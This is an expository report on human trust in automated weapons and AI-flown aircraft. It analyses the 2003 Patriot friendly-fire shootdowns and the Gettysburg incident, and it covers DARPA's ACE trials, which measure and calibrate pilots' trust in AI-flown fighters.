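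The Tornado fitted the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile because programmers had made them very broad, basing them on the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have focused on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF did not respond because it had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. A complete power failure would have disabled Mode 1 too, so the codes might not have saved the Tornado, but the board counted their absence as a contributing factor.

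The crew could not easily ask anyone else what they were looking at, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, gives less than ten seconds. Perhaps they measured from different moments. With a minute, the crew could have radioed their neighbours before accepting or rejecting the symbol, which they could hardly have done in ten seconds.

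The crew's best way to check the target would have been to wait. According to the board, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

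### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

Two days after the Tornado was lost, an F-16's equipment warned its pilot that a radar was targeting the aircraft. The pilot assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, but the radar belonged to a Patriot battery. A 2004 article in the AI Incident Database quotes Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter travelling with the Patriot troops, who saw a white flash and thought Iraqi mortars were attacking. CBS News later described the F/A-18 shootdown as the third known time a Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy, presumably counting the F-16 incident.

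The F-16 pilot's mistake resembled the Patriot crew's. The warning correctly indicated that a radar had targeted the aircraft, but not whose radar it was, and the pilot wrongly assumed it was the enemy's.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

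On the night of 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to an aircraft carrier in one of two F/A-18s near Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts Central Command's summary of what followed. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, also reported the missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the threat was real. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), citing unnamed sources, adds that the screens showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the second battery's position.

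The officer in charge at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare for a shot. But he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode and would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. Two missiles launched, and White died. In its summary, Central Command says the command centre ordered the launch, but Riggs's sources support Hawley's version, in which nobody deliberately decided to fire.

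The crew could have opened a display of the track's flight data, including its speed, which could have helped them tell a jet from a much faster ballistic missile. Riggs reports that the missiles had been launched before anyone could look. An operator can also abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that unfair hindsight. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

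It is also unclear what the radars were tracking. Central Command said that operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference created a track of a missile that did not exist, and that the Patriot interceptor, searching for its target with its own seeker, found White's aircraft instead. The speed display would probably have exposed the mistake if the radars were tracking the jet, but it might have shown a false track moving like a missile. The question is hard to settle because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

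The matching reports were weaker evidence than they seemed. Suppose that each of two radars shows a false missile once in 100 occasions. If their errors are independent, both will show one at the same time only once in 10,000. But if the same interference or software flaw causes the errors, both may show a false missile almost every time one does. The batteries used the same kind of radar and shared their tracks, so a second report added much less than a sighting by a different kind of sensor would have.

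### Two of eleven engagements

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the campaign. Nine destroyed Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18%) destroyed friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 2% to 52%. The 18% also covers only the occasions when Patriot fired. There were thousands of flights, so the chance that a Patriot would shoot down any particular allied aircraft was very small.

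The large number of flights was part of the problem. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Central Command spokesperson as saying that Patriot units did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. That makes about 15 real missiles. If Patriot's computer mistook one aircraft for a missile in every thousand flights, 20,000 flights would produce 20 false alarms, more than the number of real missiles.

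Riggs reports that hundreds of false tracks appeared during the war. If there were 200, alongside 15 real missiles, only 7% of the missile symbols represented a missile. Crews recognised many of the false tracks and did not fire, so this figure does not tell us what share of shots were mistakes. But a soldier who believed every symbol would usually have been wrong. The nine successful interceptions did not reveal this recognition problem because they showed only how well Patriot could hit a missile.

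### The Army Research Laboratory's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He was worried by what he called their "unwarranted trust in automation", Hawley recalls in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiries, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train.

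They traced the problem to what they called undisciplined automation. Patriot's designers had automated every function they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what the rest involved or whether people could do it. Over 25 years of upgrades, the operator's job had changed from controlling the weapon to supervising a computer that controlled it.

People are bad at supervising automated systems, though it sounds easier than doing the work themselves. An operator who finds and follows targets herself learns what is in the airspace as she works, but a supervisor has to keep track of it while doing very little, sometimes for hours, and then spot the computer's mistake in seconds. She also gets less practice at the skills she will need if she takes over.

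Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Hawley found that developers had not fully fixed the problem and that operators' training and procedures did not cover it. The designers counted on operators to catch these errors, but no test had checked whether they could.

The team placed little blame on the crews. It thought the soldiers had done what the Army had trained them to do, and that their automation bias was the predictable result. Hawley had made much the same argument in an unpublished paper in 1992. One of the Army's lead investigators read it after the shootdowns and told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley was therefore not simply fitting a theory to events he already knew about, but he had held this view for more than a decade when he began investigating the deaths, and he was more likely than an engineer or an air traffic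 planner to look for causes in training and trust.

### How drills taught crews to trust

The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for "rote drills" that left little room for judgment. Suppose two operators complete the same drills, in which every missile symbol stands for a real missile. One checks the speed of each track before firing, and the other fires at once. Both get every answer right, but the second is faster and may get the better mark. The drills reward firing without checking, a habit that is dangerous only when a symbol is wrong.

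They also raise trust. In Guo and Yang's model, with the starting values used earlier, 200 successes would take an operator's trust from 0.50 to 0.99. But she would have learned nothing about how Patriot treats a descending jet with a broken IFF. The Auto-GCAS test pilots, by contrast, had watched their system work at its limits. An operator needs to see the machine fail during training, preferably in several ways, to learn when to doubt it.

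Patriot crews had little chance to do this. After 1991 the Army shortened their training and put less experienced soldiers in the control vans. According to Riggs, once false tracks started appearing in Kuwait, the manufacturer's trainer could not reproduce them on the system for practice. He also cites an internal Army report which found that a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, but that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

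Riggs's account also suggests that "trust without question" is too simple a description of the battalion that shot down White. Its soldiers knew about false tracks and worried about them. They once realised they had nearly fired at a Navy F/A-18 when a contractor ran into their operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" But Riggs's sources say that the track on 2 April did not look like any false track the crew had seen. The crew had learned to recognise some of Patriot's errors but not what caused them, so an unfamiliar error looked like a real missile.

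### Other explanations for the deaths

Faulty identification equipment is the simplest explanation for the Tornado shootdown. The RAF board concluded that a working Mode 4 (encrypted) IFF would have prevented it. But nobody has reported an IFF failure on White's aircraft, so this cannot explain both cases. A missing reply is also ambiguous, because neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a faulty IFF will reply. The Army needed crews who knew this and had another way to check whether a target was friendly.

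Faulty software explains more, since narrower criteria would probably have kept the Tornado from being classified as a missile, and a system that rejected false tracks would not have reported one near Karbala. Hawley partly blames the Pentagon's process for buying weapons, which fixes requirements at the start and leaves most testing with soldiers until the end, when there is little time or money to change the design. That process explains why the flaws survived, but not why the Army, which had known about misclassification for years, still told crews to trust the system. Better software would have made that trust less dangerous, but crews still would not have been well informed about the system they were trusting.

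Command arrangements also contributed to both shootdowns. The crew that shot down the Tornado was cut off from headquarters and lacked information that might have stopped it from firing. The crew that shot down White was in contact with headquarters, but headquarters reinforced the crew's mistaken belief and then gave an ambiguous order. Better communications alone would therefore not have been enough to prevent both shootdowns. Planners had also routed the Tornado without taking account of where the Patriot batteries were.

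The best evidence that crews' trust made a difference comes from two occasions when they did not fire. Minutes after White's aircraft went down, officers at a battery about 100 miles to the south saw the symbol for the other F/A-18 change to that of a missile. They had orders to launch, but waited to examine the flight data and let the aircraft go. The next day, officers at the battery that had shot down White saw 15 missile symbols at once and lost contact with their command centre. They had authority to fire, but held back because they no longer trusted the system.

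Both stories come from Riggs's unnamed sources, and neither is an exact comparison. The southern battery was farther from the supposed impact point and had more time. Fifteen simultaneous missiles would have looked suspicious to almost anyone. Still, the crews had the same equipment and much the same training as before, and they avoided disaster by doubting the equipment. If one of the 15 symbols had been a real missile, their doubt could have been fatal.

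Under Okamura and Yamada's test, the crew overtrusted the system only if they would have done better alone, so overtrust is less certain than Hawley's diagnosis implies. A crew with a minute to consider the Tornado probably would have done better. With ten seconds, no data link and a symbol coming straight at them, they might not have. The people who put them in that position would then be responsible for the mistake, and it would reflect the Army's misplaced trust in the system more than the crew's.

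### What the Navy's Aegis crews do differently

The Navy's Aegis system also combines radar, computers and missiles, and its crews have seconds to make similar decisions. They work in a ship's combat information centre, where sailors with separate jobs can compare information and challenge one another before the captain decides. After 2003 the Army added a fire coordination centre to the battalion command post because leaving the decision to "two people inside a van" was "no longer viable". Hawley compares the new centre to the one on an Aegis cruiser.

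A larger team helps only if its members question what they see. Hawley contrasts Patriot units with the crews of nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, who watch for small errors that could lead to accidents. He says Patriot units have never met that standard. Aegis crews do not always meet it either. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

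In December 2024, during a Houthi attack in the Red Sea, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile. The jet was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that both crew members ejected before the cruiser's missile hit the jet. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18.

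The Gettysburg's IFF had failed repeatedly, but the sailors on duty did not know it was down. The data link that shared aircraft positions was also unreliable. Some of the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and a senior officer blamed this for poor coordination and a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that people did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. Navy investigators found that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. They concluded in their 152-page report that the shootdown was entirely avoidable, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025).

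The Gettysburg and Tornado cases both involved broken IFF and an incomplete picture of the airspace, even though the cruiser had a full combat information centre. The Gettysburg case is weaker evidence about trust, because the investigators emphasised poor awareness and procedure more than faith in Aegis. It also does not show that Aegis crews are as likely to hit friendly aircraft as Patriot crews were. More than 30 Navy warships took part in the fighting, but without a count of their engagements, we cannot calculate a rate to compare with Patriot's two in eleven. The case does show that an organisation that looks good on paper can fail if its members have not practised together and do not know which of their instruments are broken.

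### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which controlled air defence in Iraq, made the quickest change. After White's death it stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles in the campaign. But getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows, so the rule would have left troops exposed if Iraq had launched another. A similar restriction was still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

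The Army then added a control called Weapon Safe, which keeps launchers ready but requires an operator to consent to each engagement. An order to bring launchers to ready therefore no longer causes them to fire, as it did when White was killed. The control does less to prevent excessive trust, because an operator who believes every symbol on the display will still consent to every shot. Hawley warns that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

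Training changed less. The Army now accepts that Patriot can be wrong, and instructors cover incidents like those of 2003 and teach soldiers how to question the system's classifications. But the Army has not made training much longer, and it still moves soldiers to other jobs before they become experts. Hawley's team successfully demonstrated a more demanding course, in which experts coached crews through deliberate practice. Units gained access to the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered more important.

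In a 2006 trial of software meant to fix the problems found in Iraq, Patriot crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. The crews had also trained poorly for the trial, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to the software. After a later trial, the Pentagon's head of operational testing wrote that Patriot needed operator expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard". In 2017 Hawley reported that similar friendly-fire errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no error rates, so we cannot tell whether such errors had become less common.

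## Pilots aboard aircraft flown by AI

The Patriot crews' misplaced trust killed other people, but a pilot who lets software fly her fighter also risks her own life. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began studying pilots in this position through a programme called Air Combat Evolution (ACE). DARPA promised to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" their trust in the software, according to Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019). Calibrating a pilot's trust can conflict with increasing it, since calibration sometimes means lowering trust.

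### Why DARPA chose dogfighting

In a dogfight, aircraft manoeuvre within sight of each other, each trying to get into a position to shoot. DARPA expects dogfights to be rare in future wars. Air forces still teach new pilots to fight this way because, according to DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), a dogfight is "a crucible where pilot performance and trust can be refined". DARPA reasoned that if software could handle a dogfight, pilots would be more willing to trust it with other work.

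Dogfights also suit experiments because they have a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and physics limits what the aircraft can do. Researchers can therefore work out afterwards whether the pilot was right to leave the software in control. But because dogfights are clear-cut, they are weak evidence about more ambiguous missions, such as deciding whether a distant aircraft is hostile.

DARPA wanted pilots to give up split-second manoeuvring so they could direct the larger battle. Patrick Highland, an Air Force officer who studied trust at the University of Iowa, described the new role as "fighter manager" in a talk covered by Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*. Dan Javorsek, ACE's first manager, said DARPA would make the fights harder only after pilots were confident in the software's "bounded, transparent and predictable behaviors". This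 safeguard is sensible if the pilots' confidence is well founded, but ACE's researchers still had to find a way to check that.

### From a simulator to an F-16

DARPA began with a tournament, the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered software to fly simulated F-16s. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the simulation and practice opponents they built for the tournament at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The best of these opponents used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives positive or negative rewards, and comes to favour the actions that earn the most. This opponent trained by fighting older copies of itself much faster than real time.

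At the first trial, in November 2019, the teams' software struggled just to fly the aircraft. By August 2020 Heron Systems' program, Falco, had learned from at least four billion training examples and won the tournament. According to Aviation Week's article *DARPA*, Falco manoeuvred hard from the start to take high-angle shots, and the commentators credited it with "superhuman aiming ability". It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

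Even if Falco had only a 55% chance of winning each fight, it would win all five about 5% of the time. All five fights were also against the same person. The fights were simpler than real ones. The aircraft had only guns, and the pilot wore a virtual-reality headset with a display meant to match the information the software received. This made the contest fairer, but in a real aircraft both sides would have to get that information from sensors, which make errors.

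Javorsek warned that software trained in a simulator can come to depend on its quirks. The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights* (2021) describes the next round of simulated fights, in which two AI-flown F-16s faced one opponent. The aircraft now had missiles, so the researchers could check whether the software kept friendly aircraft out of its line of fire.

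DARPA skipped a planned stage with small drones and went straight to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. Software from four teams flew it in December 2022 against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations.

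In September 2023 the X-62A fought a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that in May 2024 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft while AI flew it at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet.

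### What DARPA disclosed and what it withheld

DARPA and the Air Force announced the dogfights in April 2024. The team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to the Air Force news release *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI during the dogfights.

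Officials would not say how often the AI had won, citing "national security", according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Ryan Hefron, who by then managed ACE, said that asking who won did not necessarily capture the nuance of the testing. The announcement also did not give the number of dogfights.

The unused switch suggests that the AI flew safely, but a pilot deciding whether to trust it with a dogfight also needs to know whether it is more likely to win than she is. Okamura and Yamada's test compares these two probabilities, but neither is public. In December 2023, after a DARPA briefing on fights between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, Kendall said, "The AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test," in remarks reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*.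 He did not explain how DARPA had structured the test or say whether he meant real flights.

### What 21 flights can prove

The 21 AI flights took place over ten months, but the live dogfights occupied only a couple of weeks at the end. In the first half of December 2022, the X-62A made 12 AI flights against simulated opponents, and AFRL says ACE shared those flights with another programme. Some of the 21 flights therefore had no second aircraft to hit, so 21 is the wrong number to use when estimating the AI's failure rate in live dogfights. Even if the AI had made all 21 flights without needing a takeover, its failure rate could still be as high as 13% per flight, by the exact version of the rule of three.

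The right denominator is the number of dogfights, which is unknown. The table uses invented numbers in its last two rows to show how much the denominator matters.

| What counts as one trial | Trials without a takeover | Highest failure rate consistent with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Every test flight | 21 | 13% per flight |
| Only flights with live dogfights, if there were 6 | 6 | 39% per flight |
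| Each engagement, if there were 10 on each of those 6 flights | 60 | 5% per engagement |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because ten engagements on one flight share the same software, weather and crew and so are not independent trials. The software also changed constantly, by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The AI in the September dogfights therefore differed greatly from the one that first flew in December, so early successes are weak evidence about the later version.

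An unused switch also shows only that the safety pilot saw no need to intervene. In the nose-to-nose passes, the pilot might not have had time to. If 1,200 miles per hour was the combined speed of the two jets, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. Even an alert pilot needs two seconds to respond to a ground-collision warning. If the AI had turned into the other jet's path at the closest point, the safety pilot could hardly have saved anyone. The crews had to rely on the limits that engineers had put into the software and on the order in which the team had built up to those passes.

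Javorsek (2022), in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, criticised the Air Force for trying to skip the long period of supervised use that self-driving cars went through. Car companies had spent 20 years driving thousands of vehicles hundreds of millions of miles, while the Air Force had one suitable aircraft and "very few" flight hours. He cited an estimate that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles to be shown at least as trustworthy as a human driver. This figure follows from the rule of three, because Americans suffered about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, and three divided by that rate is about 275 million. Javorsek wanted whole squadrons of test aircraft to fly thousands of hours, with progress measured in hours per disengagement.

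The Air Force has since begun to use more aircraft and run harder tests. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that the X-62A carried out 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights in April 2026. These flights used live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated inputs. Even if all 27 intercepts went perfectly, the true failure rate could still be about 10%. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that AI was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. The Air Force has converted several F-16s this way, which should produce flight hours much faster than one experimental jet.

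### Measuring trust during a dogfight

ACE researchers also needed to know what pilots thought of the software while it flew them. They used L-29s, old two-seat jet trainers that the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory had fitted with sensors. In the flights that The War Zone described in 2021, a safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls as the AI directed. To the pilot whose reactions the researchers were measuring, it was as if the AI were flying the jet.

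This arrangement let ACE study trust before the AI was ready to control a real aircraft. It also made the flights a less demanding test of trust, since a pilot with a colleague at the controls is in less danger than one alone with the software, and her calm might reflect trust in the colleague.

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tested whether researchers could measure pilots' trust during a dogfight without interrupting it to ask questions. Nine pilots took part in nine staged combat situations in live flight. An autonomous agent controlled the aircraft in the dogfight while each pilot had to monitor the agent and also act as mission manager.

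The second job is important because a pilot with nothing else to do may watch the autonomy constantly, whether or not she trusts it. Once she has other work, each glance at the autonomy costs her time, so her glances indicate how much checking she thinks it needs. The researchers tracked her eyes, her mental workload and her performance as mission manager, and they derived three signs of trust:

- how the pilot used her power to disengage the autonomy
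- her cross-check ratio, a measure of how much she looked over to check on the autonomy
- her mental workload, computed in real time

They compared these signs with the pilots' own reports of their trust and concluded that all three could serve as indicators.

The signs are more informative together. Suppose two pilots each spend 10% of a fight checking on the AI. The first has a low workload and finishes her mission tasks on time, so she is probably content to let the AI fly. The second is overloaded and falling behind, and may distrust the AI but be too busy to check it more often. A third pilot spends 40% of the fight checking and falls behind on easy tasks. She probably distrusts the AI, even if she never disengages it.

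Workload can also be a misleading measure of trust, because a close pass may raise it even in a pilot who trusts the autonomy completely. To address this problem, Thompson (2022) set out to identify how workload varies with conditions in the fight, such as the distance between the aircraft, and with the tasks and displays in the cockpit. This work was a master's thesis supervised by Schnell, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*. Researchers who know what workload to expect in each phase can look for pilots whose workload differs from it.

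Nine pilots are enough to show that the measurements work in a moving jet, but too few to establish what a normal cross-check ratio is. Highland and colleagues also did not determine whether the trust they measured was appropriate, which would have required comparing each pilot's behaviour with how well the autonomy was flying at the time.

### Helping pilots divide their attention

A pilot responsible for both the battle and the autonomy can neglect the battle by watching the autonomy too closely, or miss an error by the autonomy because she is absorbed in the battle. Besides the running estimate of pilots' chance of winning, ACE partly funded an experiment on where pilots direct their attention.

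Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, put pilots through live combat manoeuvres with agents that were "simulated to be in control of the aircraft". The pilots worked on non-flying tasks in the combat scenario, with and without an attention calibration system meant to help them divide their attention between those tasks and the autonomy. The researchers recorded gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. Overall task performance and trust rose with the system, and workload fell.

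The results for performance, workload and trust are encouraging, but they do not show whether the system steered pilots' attention well while they still monitored the autonomy, or whether pilots simply ignored the autonomy. Either could help pilots do better on their other tasks and feel less burdened. To distinguish between the two, researchers would have to make the autonomy err on some flights and count how many errors pilots caught with and without the system.

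The rise in trust is also hard to interpret. The attention system presumably did not make the autonomy fly any better, so the rise made the pilots' trust more accurate only if they had been too wary before. Alternatively, the pilots may have been rating the autonomy and the attention system together, since they might reasonably trust an autopilot more when something else helps them notice its mistakes.

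Engineers can also design the aircraft to adapt to the pilot's attention. In *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions*, Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) propose a safety mechanism that measures the operator's attention and adjusts the system's behaviour accordingly. A fighter could, for example, keep farther from its opponent while the pilot was studying a map, which would give her more time to react when she looked up. But it might also give up a good position each time she looked away.

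### The trust threshold

Canadian flight tests help explain why a pilot may take over from a machine even when she trusts it as much as before. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023. The two-seat light aeroplane could taxi, take off, cruise and land under software control, and a pilot on board or on the ground could take over.

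Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed cockpit videos and flight data from the tests. They estimated how much they had trusted the software at each moment, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also estimated their trust threshold, the level they had needed to leave the software in control. The person takes over when trust is below the threshold. This can happen because trust falls or because the situation becomes more dangerous, which raises the threshold while trust stays level.

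The following flight uses invented numbers.

| Moment in the flight | Trust | Threshold | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | 0.70 | 0.20 | Rests her hands |
| Gathering speed for take-off | 0.70 | 0.65 | Holds a hand over the disengage switch |
| Gust just after lift-off | 0.70 | 0.75 | Takes control |
| Cruising, an hour after switching the software back on | 0.80 | 0.45 | Rests her hands |
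| Landing | 0.80 | 0.78 | Holds a hand over the switch |

The pilot takes over after lift-off because she now needs more trust to leave the software on, and her trust has not changed. Landing requires even more trust, but she leaves the software on because an hour of smooth flying has raised hers. Someone who counted only takeovers would conclude that she distrusted the software at take-off and trusted it at landing. Watching her hand would show that she was close to taking over both times.

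The real tests followed much the same pattern. During take-off, the pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch, and the threshold fell only once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure. In cruise, the software held its course more precisely and flew more smoothly than the test pilot, and trust slowly grew. The threshold rose fastest and highest at landing, when the aircraft had to lose energy and follow a precise path to the ground.

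Impatience, as well as danger, moved the threshold. Pilots sometimes took over while taxiing because the software accelerated and braked more gently than they liked, which Wang and colleagues represent as a rise in the threshold. The engineers saw the software taxiing as they had designed it to. It would be a mistake to count such a takeover as a sign that the pilot doubted the software's safety.

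The participants made all these ratings afterwards, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody recorded trust during the flights. The participants based their ratings partly on when pilots had disengaged the software and how they had held their hands, so the curves would be expected to cross where pilots took over. The tests therefore illustrate the idea of a threshold but cannot confirm it. Most of the paper's authors also work for Ribbit, the company developing the software. A better test would ask pilots for ratings in flight, then check whether those ratings predict the next takeover.

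A high threshold does not by itself justify a takeover. Suppose the software botches one landing in 1,000 and the pilot botches one in 500. She would still do better to leave the software on, even though a bad landing is far more dangerous than a bad turn in cruise. The danger is a good reason to take over only if she can land more safely than the software, or if she has seen too few of its landings to know. Pilots will often have seen too few when the machine is new, so a cautious pilot is not necessarily undertrusting it.

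In some of the Canadian tests, however, the pilots had good information but disregarded it. To learn how the aircraft responded, the team rocked it back and forth at increasing speeds. Pilots accepted larger and faster motions when they were flying than when the software was, even though they knew the software had finer control. They seem to have valued the feeling of being in control, which the software could not give them however well it had performed.

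### Manoeuvres that no pilot would fly

Test pilots liked Auto-GCAS partly because it recovered the aircraft the way they would have. AI trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, may fly in ways that no instructor teaches. This could give it an advantage over people but also make it harder to trust. Javorsek said that software that follows fixed rules is very predictable but never does anything new, while software that relies entirely on reinforcement learning has a high potential for novelty but is very hard to explain. He favoured combining the two.

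In autumn 2025, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin let at least five AI agents fly the X-62A away from simulated missiles, in a project called Have Remy. Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot in the crew, told Aerospace America that the agents mostly did what he expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. At other times, he said, they did things he did not recognise as missile evasion.

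In one case, according to flight test engineer James Wang, the agent tried to turn left by banking right and pushing, where a pilot would have banked left and pulled. The maneuver lifted the crew out of their seats, and the agent then went into a dive. Wang called the flight "extremely nauseating".

A pilot who did not know what the agent was trying to do could easily mistake such a turn for a malfunction and take over, which might interrupt the manoeuvre that was about to save her. But if she had learned to accept every strange movement as a tactic, she might sit through a real malfunction. The Have Remy crews had some protection against both mistakes, because students had already watched the agents fly the planned manoeuvres in a simulator, and the missiles were not real.

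Lockheed Martin has presented the project as a way to make people comfortable with AI. In Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026), OJ Sanchez, who runs the division involved, stressed that "the pilot didn't have to do anything" to evade the missile. But the participants told Aerospace America that they set out to learn whether skills from simplified simulations would carry over to a real jet. They did not judge the agents by whether they evaded the missile, since some missiles were impossible to evade. The crew took control whenever the agent dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit, so the takeovers don't show how much the crews trusted the agents.

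In the Canadian tests, any abrupt nose-down motion just after lift-off made pilots stressed and distrustful, even when it was safe, whereas smooth cruising raised their trust. Consistent behaviour therefore probably helps, but most of this evidence comes from a light aeroplane in ordinary flight. None of these tests compared an agent that flew in a familiar style with an equally capable one that flew strangely, while pilots were under the stress of combat.

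Even if such a comparison favoured the familiar agent, designers would have reasons not to make the AI as predictable as possible. An agent that always pulls up too late is predictable but not trustworthy. An enemy can also exploit a fighter whose next move is easy to guess. The pilot needs to know the agent's next move without the enemy knowing it. The chevrons of Auto-GCAS give the pilot this knowledge for a much simpler manoeuvre.

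### Justified trust or complacency

As pilots gain experience with an autonomous aircraft, they will probably watch it less. DARPA wants this, since a pilot who has to watch the AI constantly cannot manage a battle, but watching it less can also be a sign of complacency.

A pilot who glances at the autonomy periodically is less likely to catch an error in time if it develops quickly. Suppose a bad manoeuvre becomes unrecoverable four seconds after it begins, and the pilot needs two seconds to recognise it and take over. She can prevent an accident only if she looks during the first two seconds. She would catch half of such errors in time if she glanced every four seconds, and a fifth if she glanced every ten.

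Suppose two pilots relax and start glancing every ten seconds instead of every four. The first pilot's AI makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 fights, and the second pilot's AI makes one once in 50.

| | Uncaught errors per 10,000 fights, glancing every 4 seconds | Uncaught errors per 10,000 fights, glancing every 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One error in 10,000 fights | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| One error in 50 fights | 100 | 160 |

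The first pilot has freed much of her attention with almost no added risk, while the second has added 60 potential accidents. Because their eye movements are identical, no measure of gaze could show which pilot's trust is justified and which pilot is complacent. During a nose-to-nose pass lasting about a second, a pilot might be no worse off looking at her map than watching.

Javorsek's measure, hours per disengagement, has the same weakness. It rises when the software improves, but also when pilots stop noticing the software's errors. Engineers could check for this by reviewing each flight's recordings and counting the errors that should have led to a takeover but did not.

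Researchers could also vary the autonomy's ability from flight to flight, or make it fail without warning in a simulator. A pilot whose trust was well calibrated would check on it more often when it flew badly than when it flew well, whereas a complacent pilot would keep looking elsewhere. The studies by Highland and Smith provide the tools for such an experiment, but neither reports this comparison.

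The comparison will become harder as the programme moves on. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI now routinely flies mock dogfights and that DARPA's next step is combat beyond visual range. James Valpiani, who led that work until July 2026, said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and how far pilots can trust it. In a dogfight, a pilot can look out of the cockpit and see whether the AI is pointing the jet at the right aircraft. Beyond visual range, the pilot would have to use a display to check the AI's view of the battle, and that display may draw on the same sensors as the AI and repeat their errors.

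## Fighter pilots and drone wingmen

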